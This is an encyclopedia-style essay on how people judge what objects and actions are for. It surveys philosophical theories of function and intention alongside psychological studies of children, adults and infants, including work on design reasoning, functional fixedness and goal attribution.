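# Whether people intuitively grasp what things are for, and whether machines can

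## What it means to grasp what something is for

People constantly judge what things are for, including tools, furniture, machine parts, gestures and customs such as shaking hands. Purpose attribution is judging, rightly or wrongly, that an object, action or activity has a certain purpose. The purpose of an object, or of one of its parts, is its function. A roof's function, for example, is to keep out rain. The purpose of an action is a goal, which is what the person is trying to bring about. Philosophers since Aristotle have asked what it means for something to have a purpose. Psychologists study how people recognise purposes and how early in life they start, and computer scientists have built systems that infer purposes from pictures, video or text.

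An object or action can have several plausible purposes, even though judging what it is for usually feels too easy to need explaining. If a mug on a desk has pencils in it, "drinking from", "holding pencils" and "keeping the desk tidy" are all sensible answers. If the mug has the name of a seaside town on it, so is "remembering the holiday". Similarly, if a man with his arms full of books walks into the doors of a closed cabinet, steps back and does it again, most people watching would say that he wants to put the books away. He may also want to clear a table or get the room ready for a meeting, and his movements don't show which of these is the purpose. Before anyone can say how well people or machines grasp purpose, they have to settle what would make an answer right.

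### What fixes the function of an object

The simplest proposal is that a thing gets its function from somebody's intention. The philosopher Karen Neander, whose view appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Artifact*, holds that a designer gives an object its function by selecting it for an effect that the designer believes or hopes it will have. The object needs no history and need not work. Users can give objects functions too. A woman who pounds in a nail with the heel of her shoe gives the heel that function on the spot. John Searle similarly says in *Social Ontology* (2006) that functions are "causes that serve a purpose", and that the purposes come from people or other animals. One person can use a stump as a chair, and a group can use a log as a bench.

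If people's intentions determine what a thing is for, a mug that the potter intends for drinks and the owner intends for pencils has two functions, and neither ranks above the other. That is awkward, because holding pencils seems to be a secondary use. In *Technical Functions*, Houkes and Vermaas (2010) ask whether every user's intentions count, or only those of engineers who design things for a living. Some functions also seem not to be intended by anyone. Marc Artiga's *A Dual-Aspect Theory of Artifact Function* gives the example of a totem pole, which strengthens a tribe's sense of identity even if no one in the tribe has that effect in mind.

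Ruth Millikan looks to history instead. *In Defense of Proper Functions* (Millikan, 1989) roughly defines a thing's proper function as what earlier things of its kind did that explains why this one exists. The thing must also be copied from those earlier things, directly or through other copies. Potters keep making mugs with the same wall and handle because earlier mugs held hot drinks and people wanted more of them. So the mug on the desk is for drinking, even though it holds pencils. Millikan distinguishes having a function from functioning as something. The mug functions as a pencil holder, just as a rock can function as a paperweight. If a factory started making handled pots because people liked keeping pencils in their mugs, the later pots from that line would have holding pencils as a proper function, though they might look no different.

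A major strength of this account is that it explains why broken things can still have functions. A can opener that cannot open a can is still a can opener, and a mug that comes out of the kiln cracked is still for drinking. Resemblance alone does not give a thing a function, so a piece of driftwood shaped exactly like an oar is not an oar. Millikan accepts the strange consequence that a perfect duplicate of the mug, formed by chance, would have no function, and she compares such cases to fool's gold.

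New inventions seem harder to explain, because the first zipper had no earlier zippers to inherit a function from. Millikan's answer is that a thing can also derive its function from whatever produced it. The function of an inventor's intention to fasten cloth is to produce something that fastens cloth, so the first zipper has that function too. (This does not make holding pencils the mug's function, since the owner's intention did not produce the mug.) An amulet against the evil eye must also get its function this way, because no amulet ever worked and later amulets therefore have no record of success to inherit.

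In *Produced to Use*, the Dutch philosophers of technology Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas (2009) tie an object's function to a use plan, a series of actions, including handling things, that someone takes to reach a goal. To make coffee, for example, someone puts water in the pot, puts coffee in the filter and switches the machine on. On their account, a person may justifiably ascribe a capacity to an object as its function, relative to such a plan, when she meets certain conditions. She must believe, and be able to justify believing, that the object has the capacity and that the plan reaches its goal partly because of that capacity. She must also either have communicated the plan to others and vouched for it, or have received it along with testimony that its designer held the same beliefs.

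On Houkes and Vermaas's theory, holding pencils can count as a function of a mug. The walls are rigid and the base is flat, which anyone can check, and practically everyone who keeps pencils in a mug got the idea from someone else. The mug is therefore a pencil holder relative to one plan and a drinking vessel relative to another, much as aspirin is a painkiller for one patient and a blood thinner for another. Drinking is the mug's proper use because it follows a plan that society has institutionalised, which typically happens when acknowledged designers drew up the plan. Houkes and Vermaas offer a theory of how function claims are justified and do not claim to describe how people actually arrive at them. A child could be very good at telling what mugs are for without being able to justify the answer.

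*Functional Analysis* (Cummins, 1975) defines a thing's function by what it contributes to a capacity of a larger system, without reference to the thing's maker or ancestors. Something the thing can do in the system counts as its function, relative to an analysis of the system's capacity, just in case the analysis adequately explains that capacity partly by appealing to what the thing can do. Suppose the system is a desk and the capacity is keeping writing things within reach. If the mug's ability to hold pencils upright is part of the explanation, the mug functions as a pencil holder, whoever made it and whatever they wanted. In the kitchen, the mug has a different function because it is part of a different system.

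This notion is useful to biologists and engineers, but it gives odd results as an account of what things are for. It implies that holding coffee is not a cracked mug's function, because the mug can't hold coffee. Millikan adds that clouds function as rain producers in the water cycle but have no purpose. Cummins concedes that people often identify a thing's function with what someone designed it to do or normally uses it for. He sets that usage aside because he is mainly interested in things like brains and societies, which have no designer.

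Beth Preston, also in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, answers by keeping two kinds of function. Plates have the proper function of holding food, which comes from their history, and they have system functions, in Cummins's sense, when they catch water under a flowerpot or press moisture out of tofu. The pencil mug is the same sort of case. Preston also doubts that the explanation can stop at intentions, because people can form the intention to put a plate under a potted plant only in a culture that already has both. Artiga objects that, with two kinds of function, an ordinary hammer has the function of driving nails twice, once from its history and once from what it does now. He proposes that the paradigm case of a function meets two conditions: people have reproduced things of that type partly because of the effect, and somebody designs, makes or uses this one for it. Drinking from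 the mug meets both conditions, but holding pencils meets only the second, so it is at best a marginal case.

| Account | Is holding pencils a function of the mug? | Is a mug that cracked in the kiln still for drinking? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neander (intention) | Yes, because the owner intends it | Yes, because the potter intended it |
| Millikan (history) | No, it only functions as a pencil holder | Yes, because its ancestors held drinks |
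| Houkes and Vermaas (use plan) | Yes, relative to a plan for storing pencils | Yes, for someone with good reason to think it sound |
| Cummins (causal role) | Yes, relative to an analysis of the desk | No, because it cannot hold a drink |
| Preston (history and causal role) | Yes, as a system function | Yes, as a proper function |

These philosophers would all agree about what an undamaged mug full of coffee is for. They disagree about objects that are broken, new or put to an unusual use, which are the cases experimenters turn to when easy ones are uninformative. Scoring "holding pencils" as a wrong answer about a mug therefore assumes an answer to a disputed question.

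One practical way to tell a borrowed use from an object's intended function is to check whether failure in that use would count as a malfunction. According to Baker (2009), in *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, an object malfunctions when it fails at its intended function although a competent person is trying to use it for that, in the conditions its makers designed it for. A mug that leaks coffee is therefore defective, but one that topples over under too many pencils is not, because it wasn't made to hold pencils.

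### One action, several purposes

For actions, the classic treatment is *Intention* (1957), by the Oxford philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. She holds that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it, the sense in which the answer gives a reason for acting. In her main example, a man is pumping drinking water into a house where the leaders of a murderous regime live. Someone has poisoned the source, and the man knows it. If we ask why he is moving his arm up and down, the answer is that he is pumping. He is pumping to fill the cistern, and he is filling the cistern to poison the household.

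The man is performing a single action, which each answer describes more broadly than the last. Each answer also gives the intention behind the action as the previous answer described it, so poisoning the household is the intention in filling the cistern, pumping, and moving the arm. "To fill the cistern" is still a correct answer, but it stops earlier in the series. Anscombe argues that the questions end once a person has said what is desirable about the thing he wants, because it no longer makes sense to ask what he wants it for.

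Many true descriptions of the man have no place in this order. His muscles are contracting, the pump is clicking out a rhythm, and his arm casts a face-like shadow on a rockery. If someone asks why he is tapping out that rhythm, he can reply that he didn't know he was. The University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe's Intention*, a teaching essay on the book, treats this reply as showing that the tapping is unintentional. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* gives the famous example of Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man but unintentionally struck his father with the same blow.

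In Anscombe's next version, the man knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his usual job. His arm movements, the water and the deaths are the same as before, but he is no longer pumping in order to poison the household. Anscombe then asks whether a man's own word can settle what he intends. A bystander who sees the pumping but hears no explanation has even less evidence of the man's intentions.

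The man at the cabinet also has a chain of goals. He walks across the room to put the books away, and he puts them away to clear the table. Bumping the doors may be an accident because he can't see over the books, or it may be part of the chain if he is trying to nudge them open. Either way, a watcher recognises a goal that he has not achieved and may never achieve. Millikan remarks that most verbs describe behaviour by what it achieves, while a few, such as "hunting" and "fleeing", describe it by what it aims at, so an animal can be hunting even if it catches nothing. Goals resemble functions in that failure doesn't change them. The man was trying to put the books away although they ended up on the floor, just as a mug that leaks is still for holding drinks.

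A person's goal can also differ from the point of an activity they take part in. Everyone in a queue at a ticket window has the goal of getting a ticket. The point of queueing is that people take turns in order of arrival, but this need not be anyone's goal, and most of them would happily go first if they could do so without being rude. Searle describes joint action as each person doing something only as part of what "we" are doing, as a violinist plays her part in a symphony. That description fits an orchestra better than a queue of strangers. Cummins's example of an assembly line is perhaps closer to the queue. A worker's function is whatever task helps explain how the line makes its product, though the worker may be there only for the wages. An observer who knew only the individual goals of the people in the queue would not know why a newcomer should wait instead of walking straight to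 the window.

### Predicting by purpose

Knowing what something is for helps in predicting what it will do. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguishes three strategies of prediction, which he calls stances, and Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues (2010), in *The Design Stance and Its Artefacts*, examine how they fit together. From the physical stance, one works out what a thing will do from its material state and the laws of nature: a mug that slides off the desk will fall. From the design stance, one assumes that the thing has a design, that its parts have functions and that they are in working order. The handle of a mug full of tea should then be cool enough to hold, and one can expect this while knowing nothing about ceramics. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expects it to act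 accordingly. The man at the cabinet will put the books down and open the doors, or look round for somebody with a free hand. (Developmental psychologists have since added a teleological stance, which needs only a goal and the circumstances and makes no assumption about beliefs.)

For Dennett, the choice among stances is practical. One can take the intentional stance towards a chess computer without first deciding whether it really has beliefs, and accurate predictions are enough to justify doing so. When the predictions fail, one falls back on a stance that assumes less. For example, a radio with a faulty part no longer behaves as designed, so predicting its behaviour requires physics.

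Vermaas and colleagues found that Dennett uses "design stance" in two senses. He argues that designers' intentions are irrelevant to function, since a person may buy an old flatiron purely as a doorstop, or anchor a boat with a mainframe computer. But when he explains how to predict the chess computer or reverse-engineer a device, he relies on what its engineers intended. Vermaas and colleagues propose splitting the stance in two. The weaker version assumes only that the object and its parts have functions. The stronger version also assumes a designer with goals and beliefs, so it includes the intentional stance and assumes more than any of the other stances. Someone who sees that the mug would hold pencils well needs only the weaker version. Someone who insists that it is really for drinking seems to be thinking about why a person made it, which involves considerably more thought, although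 the judgement appears to take only half a second.

### Four meanings of "intuitively"

Calling such judgements intuitive can mean that they are fast, that they involve no conscious steps the person could report, that the ability appears early in life without teaching, or that the judgements are generally accurate. Writers easily shift from one of these claims to another, but the claims are independent. For example, a mechanic who sees at a glance what a valve is for may do so without conscious reasoning, but only after years of training.

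A quick judgment about what something is for can be wrong, as a story of Cummins's illustrates. A visitor to some ruins sees a stone standing on a dial and assumes it is part of a sundial. In fact, the stone is a fragment of the building that fell on a zodiac mosaic and stuck there, and the local people have used it to tell the time for centuries. According to Cummins, the visitor is right about what the stone is for but wrong to think that someone put it there for that purpose. By Millikan's standard, the stone is not a copy of anything and has no proper function, so the visitor is wrong about both.

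Evidence for one of the four claims is seldom evidence for the rest. Response times can show that a judgement is fast, but not that it involved no reasoning, because some reasoning is quick. Experiments with infants can show that an ability is present at a given age, but it is much harder to show that the ability is untaught, since a ten-month-old has had ten months of watching people handle things. The answer may also differ between objects and actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites some evidence that children begin to use ideas of function and intention to sort artefacts only at quite a late stage, and that young children rely more on shape and movement.

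Accuracy is the hardest claim for experiments to support in general. They can show that people are right about the objects and actions tested, given some standard of what is right, but for the pencil mug that standard is in dispute. Houkes and Vermaas observe that people "routinely and perhaps irrepressibly" tell artefacts from natural objects, but they grant that such judgements may be contested. A judgement that people cannot help making may still be false. Even archaeologists often cannot tell what the things they dig up were for, and mugs may seem so easy mainly because everyone has grown up with them.

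## How people work out what an object is for

Someone who had never seen a mug could see that it is hollow and closed at the bottom, so it would hold a drink, and that the loop on its side has room for a few fingers. It would also hold pencils, sugar or nails. To pick the right use, the newcomer would need to know something about the people who make or own mugs. People work out what an object is for in roughly three steps: they judge from its shape and material what they could do with it, identify which of those uses are plausible functions, and choose one based on what they know about its makers and users. They need not take the steps in that order. Once they know that a mug is for drinking, for instance, they can work out that the loop is a handle.

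### What an object offers

In *The Theory of Affordances*, the American psychologist James Gibson uses "affordance", a noun he made up, for what the environment offers an animal. A surface affords support if it is nearly horizontal, nearly flat, large enough for the animal and rigid enough for its weight. If it is also knee-high, it affords sitting. Because a child's knees are lower than an adult's, a ledge can be a seat for one and not the other. A five-inch cube affords grasping with one hand, but a ten-inch cube doesn't. Affordances therefore depend on the animal's body as well as the object. They don't depend on what the animal wants at the moment, so a chair affords sitting even when nobody is tired.

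Gibson thought that people usually perceive affordances directly but sometimes make mistakes. When experimenters laid a sturdy sheet of glass over a drop, many crawling infants patted the glass but would not go out on it. Adults make the opposite mistake when they walk into a closed glass door.

An object's affordances are not enough to establish its function. Gibson's example is a stone, which can be a missile, a paperweight, a bookend, a hammer or the bob of a pendulum, but isn't for any of these uses. The same problem arises with manufactured objects. Defeyter and German (2003), in *Acquiring an understanding of design*, point out that an ashtray and a soup bowl can be so alike that they afford exactly the same activities. A person who perceived every affordance of both would still not know which one was for soup.

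Gibson also said that a postbox affords posting letters, at least to someone who writes letters and lives in a community with a postal system. This seems to stretch the idea. Anyone can see that an envelope would fit through the slot, but the box's surfaces don't show that somebody will collect and deliver it. A visitor from a place without a postal service might reasonably guess that the box was for litter.

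Shape is still good evidence, and young children use it. In *Was It Designed To Do That?* (2008), psychologists encouraged three- and four-year-olds to ask adults about unfamiliar objects. Some children then saw a use that explained the object's structure, while others saw a possible use that did not. The second group was less satisfied and more persistent in trying to find out about the object, apparently because they expected more than a demonstration of something it could do.

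### What the maker meant it to do

Adults often give great weight to what an object's maker intended. When the psychologist Lance Rips described an object that looked like an umbrella but that its creator meant to be a lampshade, people judged it to be a lampshade. Adee Matan and Susan Carey told people about an object that one person had made for tea and another used for watering flowers, and people called it a teapot. Deborah Kelemen and, separately, Tim German and Susan Johnson asked what an object was for. If someone had made it for exercising backs but its owner stretched clothes on it every day, adults tended to say it was for exercising backs.

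In *The Essence of Artifacts*, Kelemen and Carey take these results as evidence that adults reason from the design stance. In their version, an object's intended function explains the rest of what people know about it. A coffee mug is closed at the bottom, open at the top and not made of ice because its designer meant it to hold coffee.

The preference for the maker's intention varies in strength. In one of Kelemen's experiments, adults chose the original function 86 per cent of the time, according to *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children* (German and Defeyter, 2000). But in German and Johnson's experiment, more than half of the adults initially chose the designed function on no more than half of the trials. Kelemen and Carey suspect that the objects in that experiment were flawed, but the result may also mean that adults hold the principle less firmly than the umbrella and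 teapot examples suggest.

Barbara Malt and Eric Johnson produced the best-known counterexample in 1992. They described a rubber sphere that is pulled by a team of dolphins and has a large suction cup to keep it in place. A company makes and sells it to carry people over water for work or recreation. People judged that it was not a boat, even though it has exactly the intended function of one.

In earlier experiments, reported in *Does Function Provide a Core for Artifact Concepts?*, Malt and Johnson (1989) tested the idea on 12 kinds of object. They first kept each object's usual function but changed its appearance. One sweater, for example, was made of rubber, had buckles across the back and ended in gloves. On a scale from 1 (definitely not a sweater) to 7 (definitely a sweater), people gave these altered objects an average of 4.35, compared with 6.58 for ordinary ones, and five of the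 12 fell below the midpoint. Malt and Johnson then kept the usual appearance but changed the function. One object had a sail, an anchor and wooden sides, but it collected samples of sea life automatically and people could not go aboard. Seven of the 12 objects that could not do their usual job still scored above the midpoint.

Kelemen and Carey reply that people look for the best explanation of everything they know about an object instead of applying a definition. The maker's intention usually provides that explanation. Kelemen and Carey suggest that participants probably did not believe anybody would design a dolphin-drawn sphere to carry passengers when much better designs exist. This is plausible, but they did not test it. This explanation also makes their view harder to refute, because disbelief about the designer could explain almost any unexpected answer. The automatic sampling vessel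 poses a different problem. It would count as a boat if boats were for carrying anything over water, but Malt and Johnson answer that so broad a function would also include rafts and life preservers.

Malt and Johnson asked whether an object was, for example, a boat or a sweater, not what it was for. A participant could accept that the rubber sphere was for carrying people over water and still refuse to call it a boat. The results are strong evidence that intended function does not determine what kind of thing an object is, but weaker evidence about how people judge its purpose.

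### What everyone now does with it

Joo, Yousif and Knobe, in *Teleology beyond explanation*, asked people directly about purpose. They gave 800 adults short stories about objects whose use had changed. In one story, people had made metal tubes as drinking straws, but then everyone in the town agreed to use them only as wind chimes. Some participants rated, from 0 to 7, how far they agreed that the tubes were for a certain purpose. Others rated whether that purpose explained why the tubes looked and felt as they did. Half of the stories had wind chimes turning into straws instead, in case the tubes simply suited one use better.

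The original purpose scored much higher than the new one as an explanation of why the objects exist, with an average of 4.92 against 3.09. But the new purpose scored slightly higher, at 4.36 against 3.88, when the question was what the objects were for. People can evidently think that a thing is for something that doesn't explain why it exists. If the design stance means that the maker's intention alone determines what an object is for, most people don't hold it consistently.

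In further experiments, Joo and colleagues tested the reasons for the change separately. Participants rated the new purpose higher when everybody in the town used the objects that way (4.18, against 2.96 when nobody did) and when the objects worked well for it (3.91 against 2.49). Ratings were also higher when everybody agreed that the objects should have that use (3.91 against 3.22), though few real objects change their use by unanimous agreement. These averages are all fairly close to the middle of the scale, so participants were not certain that the tubes had become wind chimes.

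The number of people who use an object in a new way seems to strongly affect what others think it is for. When adults hear that someone made an object to trap bugs and that it now collects raindrops, they mostly say it is for trapping bugs. But when Deborah Siegel and Maureen Callanan told people that many users, not just one, collected raindrops in such objects, adults and children as young as five tended to say the objects were for collecting raindrops.

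### Learning from one demonstration

Most people learn what a tool is for by watching somebody use it, and a small child may need to see it used only once. In *Young children's rapid learning about artifacts*, Casler and Kelemen (2005) showed children aged two to four a pair of unfamiliar tools. The experimenter pushed one of them into a slot in a box, which turned on a light. She did not try the other tool on the light, but she held the two end to end to show the children that the tips were the same size, and the children pushed the other tool into a similar slot in another box. They then chose which tool to use to turn on the light and which to use to crush a cracker, although either tool could do both jobs.

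The two-year-olds chose the demonstrated tool 77 per cent of the time for the light and 31 per cent for the cracker. One to three days later, the figures were 75 and 25 per cent. Children of all three ages also expected an absent teacher to need the same tools, as if the function belonged to the object and was not just the experimenter's habit. In a companion experiment, four- and five-year-olds and adults usually chose the demonstrated tool even when it was out of easy reach or shut in a tight container and the other tool was easier to get. By contrast, captive monkeys that have learned to pull in food with one tool show no preference for it when another would work.

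To check whether the children were simply copying, Casler and Kelemen had the experimenter colour in a triangle with one of two crayons, and 88 per cent of the two-year-olds then chose the other crayon. Alternatively, the children may have thought that a new question called for a new tool. That would explain why they avoided the familiar tool for the cracker, but it less easily explains their answers days later and about the teacher. Each age group had only 16 children, so the percentages are rough.

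Children this young care a great deal about what the user intends. In a study that Casler and Kelemen describe, two- and three-year-olds watched an absent-minded adult pick up a good tool, apparently realise her "mistake" and swap it for a clearly worse one. Many of the children then chose the worse tool themselves.

But someone who treats a tool as being for whatever somebody did with it is not yet taking the design stance. The difference appears when the maker and the user have different purposes for an object. Matan and Carey told children that one person made an object to eat dinner from, but someone else threw it around in the park before anyone had eaten from it. When asked whether it was a plate or a frisbee, four-year-olds answered at chance in one study and did only slightly better in another. Many had trouble remembering who had made the object and why. Six-year-olds answered much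 as adults do and gave the maker's purpose as their reason.

Psychologists disagree about when the change comes. In one of Kelemen's studies, three-year-olds chose the designed function about as often as chance would predict, while five-year-olds chose it 72 per cent of the time. German and Johnson found that five-year-olds let the maker decide what an object was called, but not reliably what it was "really for". Three-year-olds sometimes give the maker's purpose too much weight. Cara DiYanni and Kelemen found that three-year-olds, but not two-year-olds, could be persuaded to choose a fluffy object over a pestle for crushing cookies if they were told the fluffy object was "made for" crushing. Kelemen and Carey place the full design stance between the ages of four and six and conclude that it is not innate, although children probably build it from innate abilities to understand physical objects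 and people's goals.

### When knowing the function gets in the way

Knowing what an object is for can make it harder to see what else it could do. The psychologist Karl Duncker demonstrated this effect, called functional fixedness, with a candle, some matches and a box of tacks. The task is to fix the candle to a wall so that it can burn, and the best solution is to use the tack box as a platform. People find this solution less often and more slowly when the tacks are in the box than when they lie beside it.

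German and Defeyter turned this into a problem for children. A toy bear called Bobo wants his lion from a shelf, but he can't reach it even from the top of a tower of all his bricks. He can reach it if the tower stands on an upturned box. Some children first saw the box with the bricks and other things inside it, and others saw everything laid out separately. The seven-year-olds who solved the problem took an average of 115 seconds if they had seen the box full and 29 seconds if they had not. The five-year-olds took 45 and 56 seconds respectively, which was not a reliable difference.

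Each group had only ten children, but German and Defeyter later got the same result with 100 children. This time, 64 per cent of the five-year-olds used the box after seeing it full, and 65 per cent after seeing it empty. Among seven-year-olds, the figures were 18 and 89 per cent.

To check that the older children hadn't simply seen more boxes with things in them, Defeyter and German invented tools that no child could have come across before, including a stick that lit up a cup and a stick that played music. The children then had to push a toy out of a tube, and only one of the sticks was long and thin enough. As the table shows, the older children were much less likely to try that stick first if they had just learned what it was for.

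| Age | Bobo's box: average time to solve, full / empty | New tools: tried the right stick first, function shown / not shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 45 / 56 seconds | 75% / 75% |
| 6 | 114 / 51 seconds | 35% / 95% |
| 7 | 115 / 29 seconds | 40% / 80% |

All the children could repeat what the sticks were for, so the younger ones had not missed or forgotten the information. Defeyter and German conclude that five-year-olds take an object's function to be any goal a user might have, while seven-year-olds take it to be the typical or intended use. On this view, fixedness is a side effect of acquiring the design stance.

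Two findings cast doubt on this explanation. If it were right, the children who were best at judging what an object's maker intended should be the most fixed on the object's usual use, but Kelemen found no such relation among three- to five-year-olds. And when Defeyter asked children to think of uses for ordinary things such as bricks, seven-year-olds kept to conventional uses more than five-year-olds did, but the difference vanished once the instructions made clear that entirely new uses were welcome. The older children may just have been more anxious to use things properly.

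Five-year-olds may not always be immune to functional fixedness. In *Functional fixedness and cooties* (2025), Lamothe, Perez and Schulz gave a version of the tube problem to 112 children aged about five to eight. The useful tool was a stick with a magnet on the end. Children who saw no demonstration solved the problem in about 6 seconds on average, while those who had watched the researcher brush away iron filings with the stick took about 32. This time the five-year-olds were as fixed as the older children. Lamothe and colleagues suggest that the magnet may have been an especially compelling tool, or that children who visit museums, where the study took place, may have firmer ideas about what things are for.

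It also mattered who had used the stick. Children took about 49 seconds after watching a group of children of their own gender use it as a magnet, but only 17 seconds after watching a group of a different gender. When children learn about a tool, they also seem to learn who it is for.

Fixedness need not involve any thought about makers. *Apes have culture but may not know that they do* (Gruber, Zuberbühler and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment in which researchers gave two communities of wild chimpanzees in Uganda a leafy stick and honey in a hole. Chimpanzees in the community that habitually uses sticks to forage dipped the stick into the honey. Those in the other community pulled off the leaves and made them into a sponge. Each group apparently overlooked a use that was obvious to the other. A learned association between an object and a job could explain this, and it could also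 explain fixedness in some of the children.

### Stored knowledge and mechanical reasoning

Munoz-Rubke (2018) describes fixedness as a clash between functional knowledge, which comes from previous learning about a tool, and mechanical knowledge, which helps people find other uses for it. Neuropsychologists also disagree about how people use even familiar tools. Laurel Buxbaum has developed the view that a person who picks up a hammer relies heavily on stored knowledge of how to hold and swing hammers. François Osiurak argues that the person instead works out what the hammer can do to a nail from properties such as weight and hardness, and that the right movements follow from this.

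Studies of brain damage can help test these views, because a patient can lose one ability and keep another. In *"What" and "how"* (1999), John Hodges, Josef Spatt and Karalyn Patterson compared three patients. Two had semantic dementia, which destroys knowledge of what things are. They did badly on questions about what familiar objects were for, but they chose and used unfamiliar tools flawlessly. The third had a disease that had damaged the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the brain. This patient knew almost as well as a healthy person what familiar objects were for, but had difficulty using them and was poor at choosing unfamiliar tools.

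Knowing what a tool is for and knowing how to make it work are therefore at least partly separate. The patients with semantic dementia also tried to deduce the uses of everyday objects from their mechanics and sometimes got them wrong, as we would expect if an object's affordances don't determine its function. These results fit Osiurak's view, but they don't settle the dispute, because parietal damage can impair both mechanical reasoning and stored knowledge of how to handle tools. Giovanni Federico and colleagues (2022) found that the thickness of one small area of the left parietal cortex predicted how well healthy people did on tests of mechanical reasoning. This helps to locate the ability, but it cannot show that people rely on it whenever they use a tool.

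### An object nobody has explained

There seems to be no published measurement of how often people correctly identify the function of an unfamiliar object without a demonstration or any context. In nearly all experiments with unfamiliar objects, researchers tell or show people a function and then test what they do with that information.

The closest evidence comes from easier tasks. Deborah Kemler Nelson and her colleagues let young children explore an object with a hinged flap, called it a "gidget" and asked them to find another one. Two-year-olds chose an object that worked the same way over one that looked more similar but worked differently. Three-year-olds did so even when nobody had shown them how the objects worked, so they must have inferred something about function from structure. But they chose between only two objects, and matching hinged flaps is much easier than working out what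 one is for.

Even after a demonstration, people do not always sort objects by function. Gruber, Frick and colleagues (2019), in *Spontaneous categorization of tools based on observation in children and chimpanzees*, showed children aged seven to 11 two tools that opened a box and two objects that only touched it. When the children then had to match objects that were not identical, only about 40 per cent paired tools with tools. One of six chimpanzees did the same. The children's result probably underestimates what they understood, because most trials rewarded them for matching identical objects and nobody had mentioned function.

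Any overall accuracy figure would also depend heavily on which objects the experimenters chose. Most adults could probably identify a chair of a completely new design, since a flat surface at knee height greatly narrows the possibilities. They would probably do much worse with obsolete dental instruments.

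## How infants and adults find the goal of an action

Someone who can't tell what an obsolete dental instrument was for might find out by watching an old film of a dentist using it. The film would show only movements, so she would have to work out what the dentist was trying to do. The two-year-olds who learned a tool's function from one demonstration had to do the same, as does anyone watching the man with his arms full of books. Observers have to infer the goal of an action because it is usually a state of affairs that doesn't exist yet.

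### Action, goal and constraint

In an influential 2003 paper, *Teleological reasoning in infancy*, the psychologists György Gergely and Gergely Csibra proposed that one-year-olds find the goal of an action by taking a teleological stance. On this account, infants relate the action to its outcome and to the physical constraints on the agent, such as walls and closed doors, and assume that the agent will reach its goal by the most efficient means available. They can do this without thinking about what the agent believes or wants.

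Csibra (2003), in *Teleological and referential understanding of action in infancy*, suggests testing whether an action is a means to some end by asking whether anyone would expect it when the end didn't call for it. For example, people pull corks out of wine bottles to get at the wine. Nobody would expect people to uncork an empty bottle, or to uncork a bottle when all the glasses were already full.

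An observer who knows two of the three elements can often infer the third by assuming that the action is efficient. If she knows that the man wants to put his books in the cabinet and sees a chair in his way, she will expect him to walk round it, or straight ahead if somebody moves it. If she doesn't know what he wants, she can guess from where his detour takes him. And if a table hides the chair from her, she can infer from the detour that something is in his way.

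The answer isn't always unique. Efficiency can identify a nearby goal, such as reaching the cabinet, without revealing the further purposes in the chain.

### A ball jumps over a barrier

Infants can't say what they expect, so psychologists measure how long they look. In the violation-of-expectation method, psychologists treat a longer look at one event than at a comparable one as a sign that the infant did not expect it. *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm* (Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon, 2024) traces the method to a 1985 experiment with a screen that swung through a half-circle like a drawbridge. After five-month-olds had got used to the screen, the researchers put a box in its path. The infants looked longer when the screen swung through the space the box should have filled than when it stopped at the box.

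Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues (1995), in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age*, applied the method to goals. They showed 12-month-olds a cartoon of a large ball and a small ball with a barrier between them. The large ball swelled and shrank, and the small one did the same. The small ball moved towards the large one, stopped at the barrier, went back, then jumped over it and touched the large ball. When repeated showings had made the infants start to lose interest, the researchers took the barrier away. The small ball now either jumped as before or went straight to the large ball.

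Infants usually look longer at something new, but these infants looked longer at the familiar jump than at the new straight path. Gergely and colleagues concluded that the infants had understood that the small ball's goal was to reach the large ball, and no longer expected a jump when there was nothing to jump over.

Other infants saw the same jump with the barrier behind the small ball, out of its way. They looked at the two endings for about the same time. The straight path was new to them too, so it is slightly puzzling that they did not look at it longer. The group may have been too small to show a difference. Gergely and colleagues' explanation is that infants stop making predictions about an agent that has not acted efficiently.

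In later experiments, nine-month-olds responded as the 12-month-olds had, but six-month-olds did not. The older infants did so even when the ball flew in over the barrier as if someone might have thrown it, so the ball evidently didn't have to look alive.

In these experiments the infants saw both the goal and the obstacle. Csibra, Bíró and colleagues (2003), in *One-year-old infants use teleological representations of actions productively*, hid one or the other. To hide the goal, they showed a large ball following a small one. The small ball went through a narrow gap between two barriers, and the large one went round them. The small ball then left the screen with the large one still behind it, so the infants never saw it caught. When the researchers widened the gap, 12-month-olds looked longer if the large ball still took the detour. Another group saw the part of the scene that had been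 out of view, where the small ball stopped. These infants looked longer if the large ball went past the small one than if it stopped beside it.

In the hidden-obstacle test, a screen covered the space that a ball jumped over. When the researchers removed the screen, 12-month-olds looked longer if the space was empty than if it contained an object. An empty space breaks no law of physics, so it is surprising only to someone who assumes that the ball had a reason to jump. Nine-month-olds failed both this test and the hidden-goal test, so they may need to see the action, the goal and the obstacle before they can relate them.

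Infants in the chase experiment might simply have found one ending more interesting than the other. Wagner and Carey (2005, *12 month old infants represent probable endings of motion events*) therefore repeated the experiment with a control for the total amount of movement and a condition that didn't begin with a chase. Csibra counts their study as a successful replication.

Infants also consider efficiency when they watch people. Amanda Woodward and Jessica Sommerville showed 12-month-olds two transparent boxes, each with a toy inside. A hand touched one box, opened it and took out the toy. The researchers then swapped the toys, and the infants looked longer if the hand went to the same box as before, which now held the other toy. When the toys had been in front of the boxes from the start, so the hand did not need to open anything, infants formed no clear expectation about which box it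 would touch.

In another experiment, Gergely and colleagues had a woman switch on a light by touching it with her forehead. When her hands were free, most 14-month-olds later used their foreheads too. When she was using her hands to hold a blanket round her shoulders, only a minority did. The other infants apparently saw that her reason for using her head did not apply to them.

### Reaching hands

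In 1998 Woodward published what became the standard test of whether infants see a reach as having a goal. An infant watches a person repeatedly reach for one of two toys, such as a bear and a ball. The toys then switch places, and the person reaches either for the same toy in its new place or for the other toy in the old place. Six- and nine-month-olds looked longer when the person reached for the other toy, even though they had already seen that arm movement. They had apparently connected the reach more strongly with the toy than with the place.

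Three-month-olds, who can't yet reach for and grasp things, look equally long at the two reaches. But after practising picking up toys using Velcro-covered "sticky mittens", they respond more like six-month-olds. Woodward and others took this as evidence that infants learn about other people's goals by pursuing their own.

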